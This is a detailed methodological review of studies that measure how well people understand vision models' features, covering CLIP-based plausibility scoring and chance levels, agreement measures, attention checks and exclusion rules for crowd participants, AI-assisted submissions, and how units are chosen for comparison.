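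### Chance level and the shared embedding space

Plausibility scores range from 0.13 to 0.35, and a description paired with an image from a different feature averages 0.19. The scores stay far below 1 because CLIP places images and texts in two separate regions of its embedding space. *Mind the Gap* (2022) described this separation, which is called the modality gap. Scores close to 0 are also rare. *CLIPScore* (2021) found no negative similarities in four collections of images and captions, and it multiplies the raw values by 2.5 to make them easier to read.

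The six models' median scores range from 0.253 to 0.274, so the highest is 8% above the lowest. Subtracting 0.19 from both leaves 0.063 and 0.084, which makes the highest 33% above the lowest. Neither percentage means much until we know each model's chance level.

Plausibility scores may need a correction for chance, because somebody who understood nothing could still score higher on one model than on another. This happened with the forced-choice task, even though its nominal chance level was the same for every model. Colin and colleagues argue that plausibility needs no correction because they score the images and descriptions of all models in one shared embedding space. But the shared space guarantees only that the same description of the same crops gets the same score, whichever model the feature comes from.

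They report a single value of 0.19, not one for each model. Averaged over all possible pairs, the similarity between a model's descriptions and its crops is the dot product of two averages:

$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} t_i \cdot \bar{c}_j = \bar{t} \cdot \bar{\bar{c}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of features, $\bar{t}$ is the model's average description and $\bar{\bar{c}}$ is its average crop. For simplicity, we assume one description per feature. With hundreds of features, the matched pairs hardly affect this average, so it is close to the model's chance level. The chance level will differ between models if their crops show different things or if their participants write differently.

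Both are likely to some extent. The crops come from different features, and if each person described only one model's features, about 25 people wrote all the descriptions for each model. A few people who write single nouns or long sentences could shift the average. Levi and Gilboa (2024) found in *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP* that CLIP places frequent concepts closer to the average vector, which makes them more similar to everything else. They measured this among images and among texts separately, so it is only indirect evidence about mismatched image-text pairs, but it suggests that a model whose features respond to common things could have a higher chance level.

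Even a small difference between models in the average score of mismatched pairs could change the ranking. ViT-B has a median of 0.273, and CLIP, the best of the foundation models, has 0.266. If mismatched pairs averaged 0.195 on ViT-B and 0.187 on CLIP, CLIP would be slightly ahead after subtracting these averages. SigLIP trails ViT-B by 0.020, which is harder to explain this way. Scoring each description on the crops of other features of the same model could settle the question without new participants.

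The researchers could also centre the vectors, as *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) does, by subtracting the average image vector from every image vector and the average text vector from every text vector. The similarity of mismatched pairs would then average about zero, and centring each model's vectors separately would give all models the same chance level. In that paper's test on photographs and captions, the average similarity between images and texts was already near zero before centring, so CLIP does not always produce an offset of 0.19.

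Even a separate value for each model would probably be too low as a baseline for understanding, because someone who doesn't understand a feature will probably name whatever the nine photographs show, not describe a random other feature. In the stingray example, the animal's name alone scores 0.261 on the crops, which is 0.071 above the mismatched average and about as high as the median for DINOv2 or DINOv3. One example doesn't show how often this happens, but the researchers could score the main object's name for every feature as a stricter baseline.

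### Descriptions that are too general

Plausibility compares a description only with images that activate the feature. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, show the weakness of such scores with a neuron that responds to pets in an imaginary collection of six pictures (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo). The neuron is active on the dogs and the cat. These three pictures all fit both "pet" and "animal", so both descriptions get a perfect score. Scores that also count the other three pictures, such as intersection over union, can distinguish the two descriptions. Intersection over union divides the number of pictures where the neuron is active and the description fits by the number where at least one of these is true. "Pet" scores 1 and "animal" scores 0.5.

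Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into a test. They took a correct description and doubled the set of images it supposedly fits by adding random ones. A good score should fall after this change, but recall, the share of strongly activating images that fit the description, did not fall for any neuron.

Plausibility distinguishes between descriptions slightly more finely than recall, because cosine similarity is a matter of degree. On nine crops of dogs, CLIP will probably rate "dog" above "animal". But plausibility doesn't measure whether the feature stays inactive on other images that fit the description. If a feature responds to dogs only when they are on grass, "dog" will fit all nine crops, and the score won't reflect that the feature is inactive for most dogs.

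Colin and colleagues acknowledge that an external scorer brings its own biases, but they use one because they think free-form descriptions cannot currently be tested directly on the evaluated models. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) had already tested descriptions indirectly in *CoSy*. They give the description to an image generator and run the generated pictures through the network being explained. Their main score is the probability that a generated picture activates the described unit more strongly than an ordinary photograph does, so chance level is 0.5.

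Kopf and colleagues also scored wrong descriptions. For output neurons of ResNet18, whose correct description is the name of a category, correct descriptions averaged 0.98 and random ones 0.47. For DenseNet161, the averages were 0.99 and 0.44. Researchers still use the method as a benchmark, for example in *LINE* (2026).

These checks used whole object categories, which image generators draw well. A sparse autoencoder feature for the edge of a stingray's eye may be much harder to draw, so a low score could result from a poor image rather than a poor description. The method also has the opposite weakness to recall. Oikarinen and colleagues found that scores based on generated images favour descriptions that are too specific. If a unit responds to all cats, pictures of black cats will activate it too, so "black cat" scores well. Using both kinds of score would catch more errors than using either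 alone.

### Agreement between people

To calculate agreement, Colin and colleagues use MPNet, a language model that turns sentences into vectors so that sentences with similar meanings lie close together. They compare every pair of descriptions that different people wrote for the same feature and average the cosine similarities. With vectors $e_1, \dots, e_n$ for $n$ descriptions, this is

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

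The 4,470 descriptions cover roughly 1,800 features, or about 2.5 per feature. Two descriptions give only one pair to compare, and three give three pairs, so the agreement on a single feature is very noisy. Averaging over hundreds of features makes a model's score more stable.

Agreement uses neither CLIP nor the images, so CLIP's biases can't affect it. It is also lower when people guess in different ways. But people can agree without understanding anything. If everybody wrote "animal" for every feature, agreement would be perfect. More realistically, the photographs for a feature that represents dogs' eyes might all show dogs' faces. If everybody wrote "dog", agreement would again be perfect, even though nobody had identified the eyes.

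Colin and colleagues report no baseline for agreement, although agreement needs one at least as much as plausibility does. Descriptions can be similar because people phrase their answers alike, or because most of a model's features appear on animals. An obvious baseline is the average similarity between descriptions of different features of the same model. Suppose descriptions of the same feature have an average similarity of 0.60 on model A and 0.55 on model B, while descriptions of different features average 0.45 on A and 0.30 on B. Model A has higher agreement, but its descriptions are less specific to the feature people were looking at, because its agreement is only 0.15 above the baseline, compared with 0.25 for model B.

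A matching test would deal with general descriptions more directly. For each description, the researchers could check whether it fits the crops of its own feature better than those of another feature of the same model. A description such as "animal" would fit many features about equally well, so it would score close to 50%. Hernandez and colleagues, whose work Colin and colleagues cite as a forerunner, judged descriptions of neurons by a related measure, retrieval accuracy.

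### Other crops and other encoders

The choice of crop has little effect on the scores. Colin and colleagues rescored all 4,470 descriptions with crops of 64, 128 and 160 pixels, and the new scores correlated with the originals at 0.910, 0.970 and 0.945, respectively. The lowest correlation for any single model was 0.843, for CLIP's features with 64-pixel crops, and the ranking of the models did not change. With full images, ViT-B and ViT-S swapped the first two places and the other four models kept their order.

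They also replaced the scorer, CLIP ViT-B/16, with six other encoders trained on images and text. The first column of numbers gives the rank correlation between each encoder's scores for single descriptions and the original scores. The other columns give each model's median.

| Scorer | Correlation | ViT-B | ViT-S | CLIP | DINOv3 | DINOv2 | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 (original) | – | 0.273 | 0.274 | 0.269 | 0.260 | 0.259 | 0.253 |
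| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.907 | 0.224 | 0.225 | 0.213 | 0.205 | 0.205 | 0.194 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.870 | 0.239 | 0.238 | 0.226 | 0.221 | 0.222 | 0.205 |
| OpenCLIP ConvNeXt-B | 0.860 | 0.354 | 0.356 | 0.344 | 0.338 | 0.337 | 0.320 |
| SigLIP | 0.791 | 0.082 | 0.087 | 0.045 | 0.043 | 0.045 | 0.021 |
| SigLIP2 | 0.706 | 0.054 | 0.061 | 0.031 | 0.030 | 0.027 | 0.012 |
| BLIP | 0.699 | 0.396 | 0.391 | 0.316 | 0.370 | 0.372 | 0.264 |

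The correlations in this table run from 0.699 to 0.907. The paper's text gives higher values, 0.83 to 0.94 for four of the encoders and 0.74 to 0.75 for SigLIP2 and BLIP, without explaining the difference. The table also lists a median of 0.269 for CLIP's features under the original scorer, but the main results list 0.266.

The two supervised models rank first and second with every scorer, and SigLIP ranks last. ViT-B's lead over the best foundation model is larger with each of the six alternative scorers than with the original. This is good evidence that the broad result does not depend on one version of CLIP.

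The absolute values depend on which encoder is the scorer. ViT-S scores 8% higher than SigLIP with the original scorer, but about four times as high as SigLIP when SigLIP is also the scorer. Each encoder has its own offset, and *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) found that the size of the modality gap changes as the encoders grow. The published chance level of 0.19 therefore applies only to the original scorer, and no chance level has been reported for the other six.

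### CLIP as the judge of its own features

The original scorer is the same version of CLIP as one of the six models under test. Its image encoder contains the features that participants were describing for that model, so it may register them more clearly in the crops than it registers those of other models. Colin and colleagues reply that keeping the scorer fixed holds its biases constant. This controls for a bias that affects all models equally, such as a general preference for short sentences, but not for a preference for CLIP's own features.

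The lead of CLIP's features over DINOv2's depends on which encoder does the scoring. It is 0.010 with the original scorer and 0.004 with OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, and the two are level with SigLIP. With BLIP, CLIP's features are 0.056 behind DINOv2's and fall to fifth place. This pattern is consistent with CLIP having a modest advantage under its own scoring. But encoders don't always favour their own features, since SigLIP's features come last when scored with SigLIP, and BLIP gives unusually low scores to both CLIP and SigLIP. CLIP ranks below the supervised models under every scorer, but its place among the foundation models is uncertain.

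Swapping encoders can't reveal a bias that all seven share. All were trained on images paired with text, and captions mention objects more often than subtle textures or shapes. The supervised models were trained to classify objects, so their features may suit these encoders particularly well. An accurate description of an unusual texture in a DINOv2 feature could score low because no encoder matches the words to the image.

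### Confidence

Average confidence varied little between models, from 3.38 for SigLIP to 3.68 for DINOv2. Yet DINOv2 came fifth of six in plausibility and last in the pointing task. Colin and colleagues conclude that a model can feel more interpretable than it is. They note that other researchers have treated DINOv2 as a reference for interpretable representations, a view that the confidence ratings alone would have supported.

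The conclusion depends largely on DINOv2. Across all six models, the rank correlation between confidence and performance, calculated from the published averages, is 0.26 for plausibility and 0.09 for pointing. Without DINOv2, it rises to 0.70 and 0.90. Five or six models are too few to establish whether confidence and performance are closely related.

The differences in confidence are also uncertain, because some people rate everything highly. If people's personal averages have a standard deviation of 0.5 and each model has 25 raters, the difference between two models is uncertain by about 0.28 points in either direction. DINOv2 leads SigLIP by 0.30 points and second-place ViT-B by only 0.07.

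Confidence ratings may be more useful for studying single features than for ranking models. When a description scores low, the rating helps to show whether the participant had no idea or had a clear but wrong one. Colin and colleagues sort example features by confidence and description quality. Features that people describe confidently but badly are more worrying for users who rely on explanations, because those users have no reason to look further.

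## Checking that participants paid attention

Someone who clicks without looking at the images still gets about half of the forced-choice trials right, and their answers carry no information about the unit. Participants in paid online studies have a reason to do this, since they earn more per hour if they finish sooner. Researchers therefore limit who may take part, build checks into the experiment and discard the answers of people who fail them. When they compare models, they also have to make sure that the participants for each model were about equally attentive.

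### What each check catches

Entry requirements keep out people who are likely to answer badly. Zimmermann and colleagues relied on Mechanical Turk workers' approval records. A good record only shows that earlier clients accepted a worker's answers, and some clients may not have checked them closely. Colin and colleagues recruited native English speakers on Prolific who reported no visual impairment and used a laptop or desktop computer. These conditions suit tasks in which people write English sentences and click on small parts of a picture.

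Practice trials catch people who have misunderstood the task. In the 2023 study, participants did at least five hand-picked trials with feedback and had to get them all right before starting the main experiment.

Catch trials are trials with an obvious answer, scattered among the ordinary ones to detect participants who have stopped paying attention. In theirs, Borowski and colleagues used a copy of a reference image as a query image, so participants only had to spot the duplicate. A catch trial should require only attention. If participants also have to work out what a unit responds to, the check removes people who lack the ability the experiment is meant to measure.

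To exclude people who rushed or got distracted, Zimmermann and colleagues discarded anyone who finished in less than 135 seconds, took more than 2,500 seconds, or spent less than 15 seconds on the instructions. The lower limit on total time excludes only people who rushed extremely, because everyone did at least 50 trials, including practice and catch trials, and 135 seconds leaves less than 3 seconds for each. The payment of $2.79, at a target of $15 an hour, implies that the researchers expected the task to take about 11 minutes.

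A limit on repeated responses catches people who keep pressing the same button. Zimmermann and colleagues excluded participants who chose the upper image or the lower image in more than 90% of trials. This limit almost never excludes an honest participant. If the correct image is equally likely to be at the top or the bottom, somebody who answers all 40 trials correctly has about a 1 in 50 million chance of exceeding it. But participants can easily get around the limit by alternating between top and bottom.

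Repeat participants are a problem even when they pay attention. They have had extra practice and feedback, and may have learned that ruling out one of the images is often enough. They also count as two participants, although their answers are not independent. Zimmermann and colleagues meant to block them, but a technical fault let some through, so they dropped these people's data and recruited replacements.

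### Two sets of rules

The 2023 and 2026 studies used similar checks with different thresholds.

| | Zimmermann and colleagues (Mechanical Turk) | Colin and colleagues (Prolific) |
|---|---|---|
| Practice trials | All correct within a few attempts | At least 4 of 6 correct |
| Catch trials | At least 4 of 5 correct | All 4 correct |
| Duration | 135 to 2,500 seconds | Within 3 standard deviations of the mean |
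| Passed | 76,000 of 133,310 trials (57%) | 377 of about 440 people (86%) |

Of the 57,310 trials that Zimmermann and colleagues rejected, 10,570 failed only because the worker had taken part before. Excluding these from the total, 62% of trials passed. The remaining gap with 86% may partly reflect the quality of the two platforms, but the tasks and rules also differed, and the 62% is a share of trials, while the 86% is a share of people.

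Limits on duration in seconds can be fixed before anyone takes part, whereas a limit in standard deviations depends on how long everyone else took. Suppose 39 people take 12 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 3 minutes, and one more leaves the page open for three hours. The mean rises to about 16 minutes and the standard deviation to about 26, so the upper limit becomes roughly 95 minutes and the lower limit falls below zero. The rule excludes the three-hour participant, but it cannot exclude anyone for being too fast, as is the case whenever the standard deviation is more than a third of the mean. The rule in the 2026 study may therefore have excluded slow participants but missed hasty ones, who would then have to be identified by the catch trials.

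### What a guesser can get past

A catch trial with two options still gives a blind guesser a 50% chance. There are 32 equally likely patterns of right and wrong answers on five trials. One has no mistakes and five have a single mistake, so the probability of getting at least four right is

$$\frac{1 + 5}{32} = 18.75\%$$

Almost one guesser in five would pass this check. A guesser has a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five practice trials right in one attempt and about a 9% chance of doing so within three attempts, so the chance of passing both checks is about 1.7%. This assumes that the guesser learns nothing from the feedback. If the same practice trials were repeated after a failed attempt, a participant could pass by remembering the answers.

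The 2021 experiment with partly covered photographs had weaker checks, although Zimmermann and colleagues had fixed all five of their exclusion rules before collecting data. Participants had to get only two of three catch trials right, which a guesser would do half the time. They also had up to five attempts to get all four practice trials right, which a guesser would manage 28% of the time, so about 14% of guessers would pass both checks. The group that saw no explanations did not have to pass the practice trials, so half of its guessers could have passed. This would make the measured baseline of 60% too low, but probably not by much. Even if one in ten people in that group had been guessing, the others would have scored only about 61%.

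Most inattentive people, however, pay attention on some trials and click through others. The share of trials that a participant answers without paying attention is called the lapse rate. The next table shows how likely people with different lapse rates are to pass, assuming they always answer correctly when they are paying attention.

| Lapse rate | Passes with 4 of 5 correct | Passes with 4 of 4 correct |
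|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | 90% |
| 15% | 95% | 73% |
| 50% | 63% | 32% |
| 100% | 19% | 6% |

Someone who ignores half of the trials still has more than a 50% chance of passing the 2023 rule. Requiring all four answers to be correct is stricter. The figures in the last column are for trials with two options. Guessing should succeed less often in the 2026 study, where people had to click on a picture or write a description. Under either rule, catch trials remove most people who never pay attention, but few of those whose attention lapses occasionally.

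### How lapses change a comparison

Occasional lapses are enough to make two equally understandable models look different. If $\lambda$ is the lapse rate, $p$ the accuracy of people who are attending and $g$ the accuracy of those who are not, then

$$\text{observed accuracy} = (1 - \lambda)\,p + \lambda g$$

Suppose that, for both models, participants are right on 83% of trials when they pay attention and 50% when they don't. If their attention lapses on 5% of trials for one model and 15% for the other, the scores are 81.4% and 78.1%. This gap is as large as the published one between ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32. Nobody has shown that lapse rates in the 2023 study differed by this much, but the catch trials would not have prevented it, since participants with a lapse rate of 15% pass the check 95% of the time.

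Lapses also shrink real differences. If the true scores are 88% and 80% and everybody lapses on 10% of trials, the observed gap is 7.2 points instead of 8. Lapses shrink the difference between a score and a measured baseline too, so subtracting the baseline does not correct for them. With a true score of 83% and a true baseline of 60%, the difference is 23 points with full attention, 21.9 with a lapse rate of 5% and 19.6 with a rate of 15%.

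Inattentive participants can also lower the median scores in the pointing task. If they make 10% of the clicks, and all of those clicks score below the median, the reported median is the score at the attentive participants' 44th percentile.

Researchers can estimate the lapse rate from the catch trials. With two options, a person who isn't looking gets a catch trial wrong half the time, so the lapse rate is roughly twice the share of catch trials that people miss. In Borowski and colleagues' two laboratory experiments, participants missed 2 of 180 catch trials and 13 of 736, which correspond to lapse rates of about 2% and 4%. The researchers judged it unnecessary to exclude anyone. At an observed accuracy of 92%, a lapse rate of 2% lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point.

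This estimate becomes unreliable after participants have been screened. The four-out-of-five rule removes anyone who missed more than one catch trial, so the remaining participants look more attentive than they are. Researchers could add a few catch trials that don't count towards exclusion and use only those for the estimate. With 63 participants and five such trials each, a lapse rate of 10% would be uncertain by about 5 percentage points in either direction. This is precise enough to detect a large difference between two models, but not a small one.

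### When exclusion goes too far

Stricter rules also remove careful people. Someone who slips on one catch trial in 20 will get at least four out of five right 98% of the time, but four out of four only 81% of the time. If slips happened at random, this would only make the experiment more expensive. But people who find the task hard are probably more likely to fail the practice trials, and perhaps the catch trials too, so those who remain may be unusually good at it.

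When comparing models, the main danger is that the rules exclude more of the weaker participants for one model than for another. Suppose half of the people who sign up would score 85% and the other half 75%, on both of two models. For the first model, 90% of the stronger half and 60% of the weaker half pass the checks, and those who pass average 81.0%. For the second, 90% of the stronger half still pass but only 30% of the weaker half do, and the average is 82.5%. The second model scores 1.5 points higher although people understand both equally well.

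This could happen if the practice trials used each model's own units and one model's units were harder. Using identical practice and catch trials for every model avoids this problem. In 2021, Zimmermann and colleagues used identical trials for the groups that saw different kinds of explanation, but not for the group that saw none. People who see one confusing explanation after another could still get tired or frustrated, stop trying and miss catch trials, which would have a similar effect.

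Recruiting until a fixed number of people have passed can hide differences in pass rates between models. Zimmermann and colleagues recruited for each model and kind of explanation until 63 people had passed. At the overall pass rate of 57%, that takes about 110 participants, but one model might have needed 80 and another 150. Publishing the pass rate for each model would show whether they differed.

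Random assignment addresses a different problem, which is that the people who sign up for one model may differ from those who sign up for another. For example, participants recruited for one model on a weekday morning may have a different lapse rate from those recruited for another on a Saturday night. If the software instead assigns each person a model at random, any difference between the groups at the start is due to chance, and the usual statistical tests account for it. Differences can still arise later, when people drop out or fail the checks, so researchers also need to compare pass rates.

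Choosing the exclusion rules after seeing the results also makes false positives more likely. A researcher might notice that two models differ significantly if participants must pass all five catch trials, but not if they need only four, and then justify requiring five. If three independent analyses each have a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is 14%. Analyses that use different exclusion rules share most of their data, so the increase is smaller than that.

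Fixing exact rules in advance removes this freedom. Colin and colleagues describe their checks as pre-specified. According to the main text of the 2023 paper, participants had to get all practice trials right within two attempts to be included, but the appendix says they had up to three. The discrepancy probably matters little, because someone guessing blindly has a 1% to 2% chance of passing both the practice and the catch trials under either rule. Still, a dated public record would have shown which rule applied.

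Zimmermann and colleagues also published the responses they rejected, so anyone who disputes a rule can apply stricter or looser limits to the data and check whether the nine models still score about the same.

### Experts and lay participants

Borowski and colleagues found no significant difference in performance between 10 experts and 13 lay participants (p = .44), although they had expected the experts to do better. If expertise made a large difference, a few specialists among one model's participants could distort its score, and results from crowd workers would be a poor guide to what researchers understand.

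With only 23 people, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of a few points. The experts' results showed no clear pattern when divided by how well they knew this kind of synthetic image. When the references were synthetic images, the more experienced experts did worse in one experiment and better in the other, and some subgroups had only one person.

In 2021, two members of Zimmermann's team took their own test. They had designed the task, were certainly motivated and saw the same photographs several times, so the team treats their results as an upper limit for human performance. They did only 1 to 6% better than the Mechanical Turk workers. The team takes this, together with reaction times of about 4 to 9 seconds per trial, as evidence that the workers were making an effort. The workers also agreed with each other on individual trials more often than they would have by clicking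 at random.

These results support using lay participants for everyday photographs, where knowing about neural networks seems to help little and recognising a dog's eye or a striped texture takes no training. The results don't show that lay people could replace radiologists in an experiment on X-ray images, where untrained people may not be able to see the feature. A gap of 1 to 6% is small when the question is whether crowd workers can do the task at all, but it is about as large as most of the differences between models.

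### Answers written by AI

All of these checks were designed to detect people who don't try, but a participant can now pass them without effort by asking a chatbot. Estimates of how often this happens vary greatly between platforms.

The best evidence on AI use by Prolific workers comes from Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly and matched them with 712,930 study submissions made between December 2022 and February 2026. About 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but it contributed to only 1.0% of submissions (0.7–1.3%), with no detectable increase over time. 21 of the workers accounted for 64% of the AI-assisted submissions.

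The true rate could be higher, because three quarters of these workers also used other AI services more than once a month, and Sehgal and colleagues did not have those histories. It could also be lower, because weekly ChatGPT users probably use AI more often than the average participant.

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, suspected over 80% of their participants on Mechanical Turk of having used AI for at least one written answer, but under 10% of those on Prolific. Both groups had approval rates above 98%. They surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy in July and August 2025, and recorded keystrokes, pasting and switching between browser tabs. They could not confirm their suspicions and had only about 50 participants per condition, but such a wide gap between platforms is unlikely to be due to chance.

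Xu and Malkin's figure for Prolific doesn't necessarily contradict the 1% that Sehgal and colleagues found. A survey with several written questions gives people more opportunities to use a chatbot than the average study does, and they counted anybody who seemed to have used one even once.

If 1% of the 377 participants whom Colin and colleagues kept had used AI, that would be about four people. If all four had been describing features, they would have written about 3% of the descriptions, too few to affect the ranking much unless most of them had worked on the same model. If AI use were as common as Xu and Malkin suspect it is on Mechanical Turk, the scores would largely measure how well chatbots understand the explanations. The answers that Zimmermann and colleagues collected there for their 2023 study are probably not affected, because chatbots that could interpret images were not yet widely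 available.

The description task is the most vulnerable of the three to AI use, because a participant can give a chatbot a screenshot of the nine photographs and heatmaps and paste its answer into the form. Xu and Malkin found that suspected AI answers were longer and more detailed than the others, which could change their plausibility scores. Agreement between descriptions could also rise, since AI answers tend to vary less than people's. But the effect on agreement is small when few people use AI, because few pairs then consist of two AI descriptions. If chatbots write 10% of the descriptions, only about 1% of pairs are both AI-written, compared with 64% if they write 80%.

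Participants are less likely to use AI when choosing between two images or clicking on a feature, because these tasks are quick. A person who needs less than ten seconds to pick an image would lose time by taking a screenshot and asking a chatbot, 40 times in a row. Avoiding written answers is not enough to prevent AI use. Of the submissions with AI help that Sehgal and colleagues found, 53% involved choices, ratings or exact answers, which Prolific's own AI detector does not screen.

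That protection disappears if the AI operates the browser itself. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) warns that such agents can interpret screenshots and complete a whole experiment without supervision. These agents still seem to be rare. Sehgal and colleagues cite an estimate that they make up no more than 1% of respondents on most platforms, and Xu and Malkin saw none in their survey. When Xu and Malkin tested three agents, the agents often identified themselves as AI and refused to answer surveys meant for people.

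AI undermines catch trials and practice trials more than any other check. Xu and Malkin note that chatbots handle ordinary attention checks arguably better than people do, so a stricter threshold can increase the share of AI users among those who pass. Suppose 10% of participants use AI and always pass, while the rest are careful people who fail one catch trial in 20. If everyone has to pass all four catch trials, AI users make up 12% of those who pass.

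Entry requirements based on approval rates don't help much either, because clients on Prolific approved 99.6% of the submissions with AI help and 99.7% of the others. Sehgal and colleagues could confirm in 60 cases that the instructions had prohibited AI, and the workers were paid in all of them. Limits on repeated responses don't stop a chatbot, and a minimum duration stops only an agent that works faster than a person could.

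Recording how people produce their answers works better. A description that appears all at once, just after the participant returns from another browser tab, is suspicious even if its wording is not. Blocking copy and paste is less useful. Xu and Malkin found that it reduced AI use on Mechanical Turk but also lowered the quality of the data. They also asked one group of 50 Prolific participants not to use AI and detected no AI use in that group, but use was already low on Prolific, so this doesn't show that the request made a difference. For the pointing task, researchers could record the path of the mouse, although an AI agent might learn to imitate a human path. Researchers should set the threshold for exclusion in advance and apply the same one to the participants for every model.

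## Choosing features and explanations that can be compared across models

Even if a task has the same chance level on two models and the participants for both are equally attentive, the scores can mislead if one model's features come from its last layer and the other's from an early one, or if one model's explanations are clearer. Researchers who compare models have to decide what kind of unit to test, which units to pick, how to explain them and how many answers to collect about each. Even using the same settings for every model can favour some of them.

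### Neurons or dictionary directions

In the study that tried to control for the semantic confound, Colin and colleagues also tested whether the type of unit affects which of two models scores higher. They compared ResNet50 with VGG16, a slightly older convolutional network, and collected 16,835 responses from 481 people, of whom 392 passed the checks. Each participant did forced-choice trials on either single neurons or directions from a learned dictionary.

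Colin and colleagues paired each of 80 neurons per network with a direction in the activations of the neuron's layer. They took the 300 images that activated the neuron most and used a method called CRAFT to find ten candidate directions. CRAFT approximates the table of activations by the product of two smaller tables without negative numbers. One contains the directions, and the other contains the strength of each direction in each image. The researchers kept the direction that was most often the strongest of the ten. A direction picked at random might have been noise. Picking the one that mattered most to the network's decisions would have given directions an unfair advantage over neurons, which had been chosen without regard to importance.

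With matched categories, participants chose correctly this often:

| | Neurons | Dictionary directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 76.2% (±1.6) | 85.1% (±1.4) |
| VGG16 | 77.1% (±1.6) | 81.5% (±1.5) |

VGG16 led ResNet50 by 0.9 points with neurons, well within chance variation, but ResNet50 led by 3.6 points with directions. Colin and colleagues attribute the change to superposition. On their scale of how concentrated each direction is, from 0 (it draws equally on all neurons in the layer) to 1 (it coincides with a single neuron), ResNet50's directions averaged 0.40 and VGG16's 0.45. If a model spreads its features over more neurons, a test of single neurons will understate how well people could understand it. This explanation is plausible, but comparing two networks can't establish that the spread caused the difference.

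The evidence for the 3.6-point lead is modest. The published p-value of .016 is from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give .032. Showing that the type of unit affects the comparison also requires the lead to differ between the two types. It differs by 4.5 points, with an uncertainty of about ±3 points when the four published intervals are combined. But those intervals seem to cover only the variation between participants, who all judged units from the same sets of 80. If scores for single units have a standard deviation of 15 points, as in the 2023 pilot, the average of 80 units is uncertain by more than 3 points. A new set of neurons might therefore not show the same difference.

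The layer a feature comes from matters too. Accuracy on directions rose with depth in both networks (correlations of 0.35 and 0.38), while the correlations for neurons were weaker and not significant after correction for multiple tests. A model whose directions came mostly from late layers would therefore have an advantage over one whose directions came from early layers. Colin and colleagues avoid this in their comparison of six models by testing only each model's last internal representation.

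Scores from different experiments are hard to compare, even when the type of unit is the same. In their two-network study, Colin and colleagues measured 78.8% for ResNet50's neurons before matching the categories. They cite 83.0% (±2.0), read off a chart, from the 2023 experiment, and treat their result as a successful replication because the units were not exactly the same. But the 4.2-point gap between these two measurements of one network is larger than the gap they found between two networks.

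### A few very obscure units

In an automated version of the forced-choice task, VGG16 scored 89.3% and ResNet50 scored 87.4%, with neurons as the units. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel replaced the participants with a program that computes how similar each query image looks to the reference images and predicts which query image activates the unit. According to Colin and colleagues, the program's scores correlated strongly with the 2023 human results.

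Most models had many units that scored well, and they differed mainly in how many units scored very badly. Researchers often attribute these low-scoring units to superposition. If that is right, a ranking based on neurons may largely reflect how many neurons in each model are too mixed for people to understand, and a dictionary could separate some of these mixtures into directions that people can understand.

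A model's average can hide this pattern. Suppose people score 85% on ordinary units and 55% on obscure ones, and 5% of model A's units are obscure but 20% of model B's. B's average is lower only because it has more obscure units, but a reader who sees just the averages, 83.5% for A and 79% for B, could conclude that all of B's units are slightly harder. The median is 85% for both models, so it hides the difference completely. The six-model study reports medians because its scores do not follow a bell curve. If its models also differ mainly in their worst features, the medians will miss much of the difference. It would help to report the share of features on which people do no better than a measured baseline, although researchers need several answers per feature to estimate it.

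### Random units or shared images

For their 2023 comparison, Zimmermann and colleagues chose 84 random units from each model. They picked each unit by drawing a layer, with every eligible layer equally likely, and then drawing a unit from that layer. Drawing directly from all units would have favoured later layers, which usually have more units in convolutional networks. But their method favours individual units in small layers, so a unit in a layer of 64 is 32 times as likely to be picked as one in a layer of 2,048.

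The eligible layers also differed between designs. Most of the convolutional networks used convolution layers, normalisation layers and the outputs of larger blocks, but GoogLeNet used only the last layers of each block, and the vision transformers used only the feedforward layers. A transformer may have no exact equivalent of a convolution layer, so some mismatch is unavoidable between designs this different.

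Randomly sampled units might also detect different things in different models, such as dogs' eyes in one and brick walls in another, and many of the units may have little effect on the model's answers. Colin and colleagues therefore started from images instead of units. They grouped the 1,000 ImageNet categories into 559 broader ones, drew one image at random from each, and used the same 559 images for all six models. For each image, they selected the three features that mattered most to the model's prediction. This gives 559 × 3 = 1,677 trials per model.

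To measure importance, they trained a simple linear classifier on top of each model and computed

$$\text{importance of feature } k = z_k \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial z_k}$$

where $z_k$ is the feature's activation and $f$ is the classifier's score for the category. A feature with an activation of 4 that raises the score by 0.5 per unit of activation has an importance of 2. For a picture of a traffic light, the procedure finds the features that each model uses most to recognise the traffic light. They may still look quite different, and that is part of what the study compares.

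A random sample estimates how well people understand a typical unit. The 2026 method instead estimates how well they understand the features behind a model's decisions, which is closer to what a user needs. But the top three features could account for most of the classifier's score on one model and only a small part of it on another. The 1,677 trials would then cover the first model's decisions much better. Publishing that share for each model would show whether this is the case.

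Colin and colleagues excluded features that are active on more than 10% of image patches, which removed between about 7 and 90 candidates, depending on the model. Features that are active almost everywhere are probably hard to point to, so removing 90 of them from one model and 7 from another may raise the first model's score more.

### Features that count more than once

The same feature can be among the top three for several images, so the 1,677 trials may cover fewer than 1,677 different features. The next table gives the number of different features per model and three figures about the sparse autoencoders.

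| Model | Different features | Trials per feature | Variance reconstructed | Features found again with a second seed | Change in score with only these features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 1,012 | 1.7 | 71% | 65% | −0.1 points |
| ViT-B | 1,305 | 1.3 | 72% | 80% | +0.4 |
| CLIP | 545 | 3.1 | 73% | 50% | −3.3 |
| SigLIP | 896 | 1.9 | 90% | 77% | +2.9 |
| DINOv2 | 1,119 | 1.5 | 80% | 84% | −1.2 |
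| DINOv3 | 1,018 | 1.6 | 82% | 51% | −0.5 |

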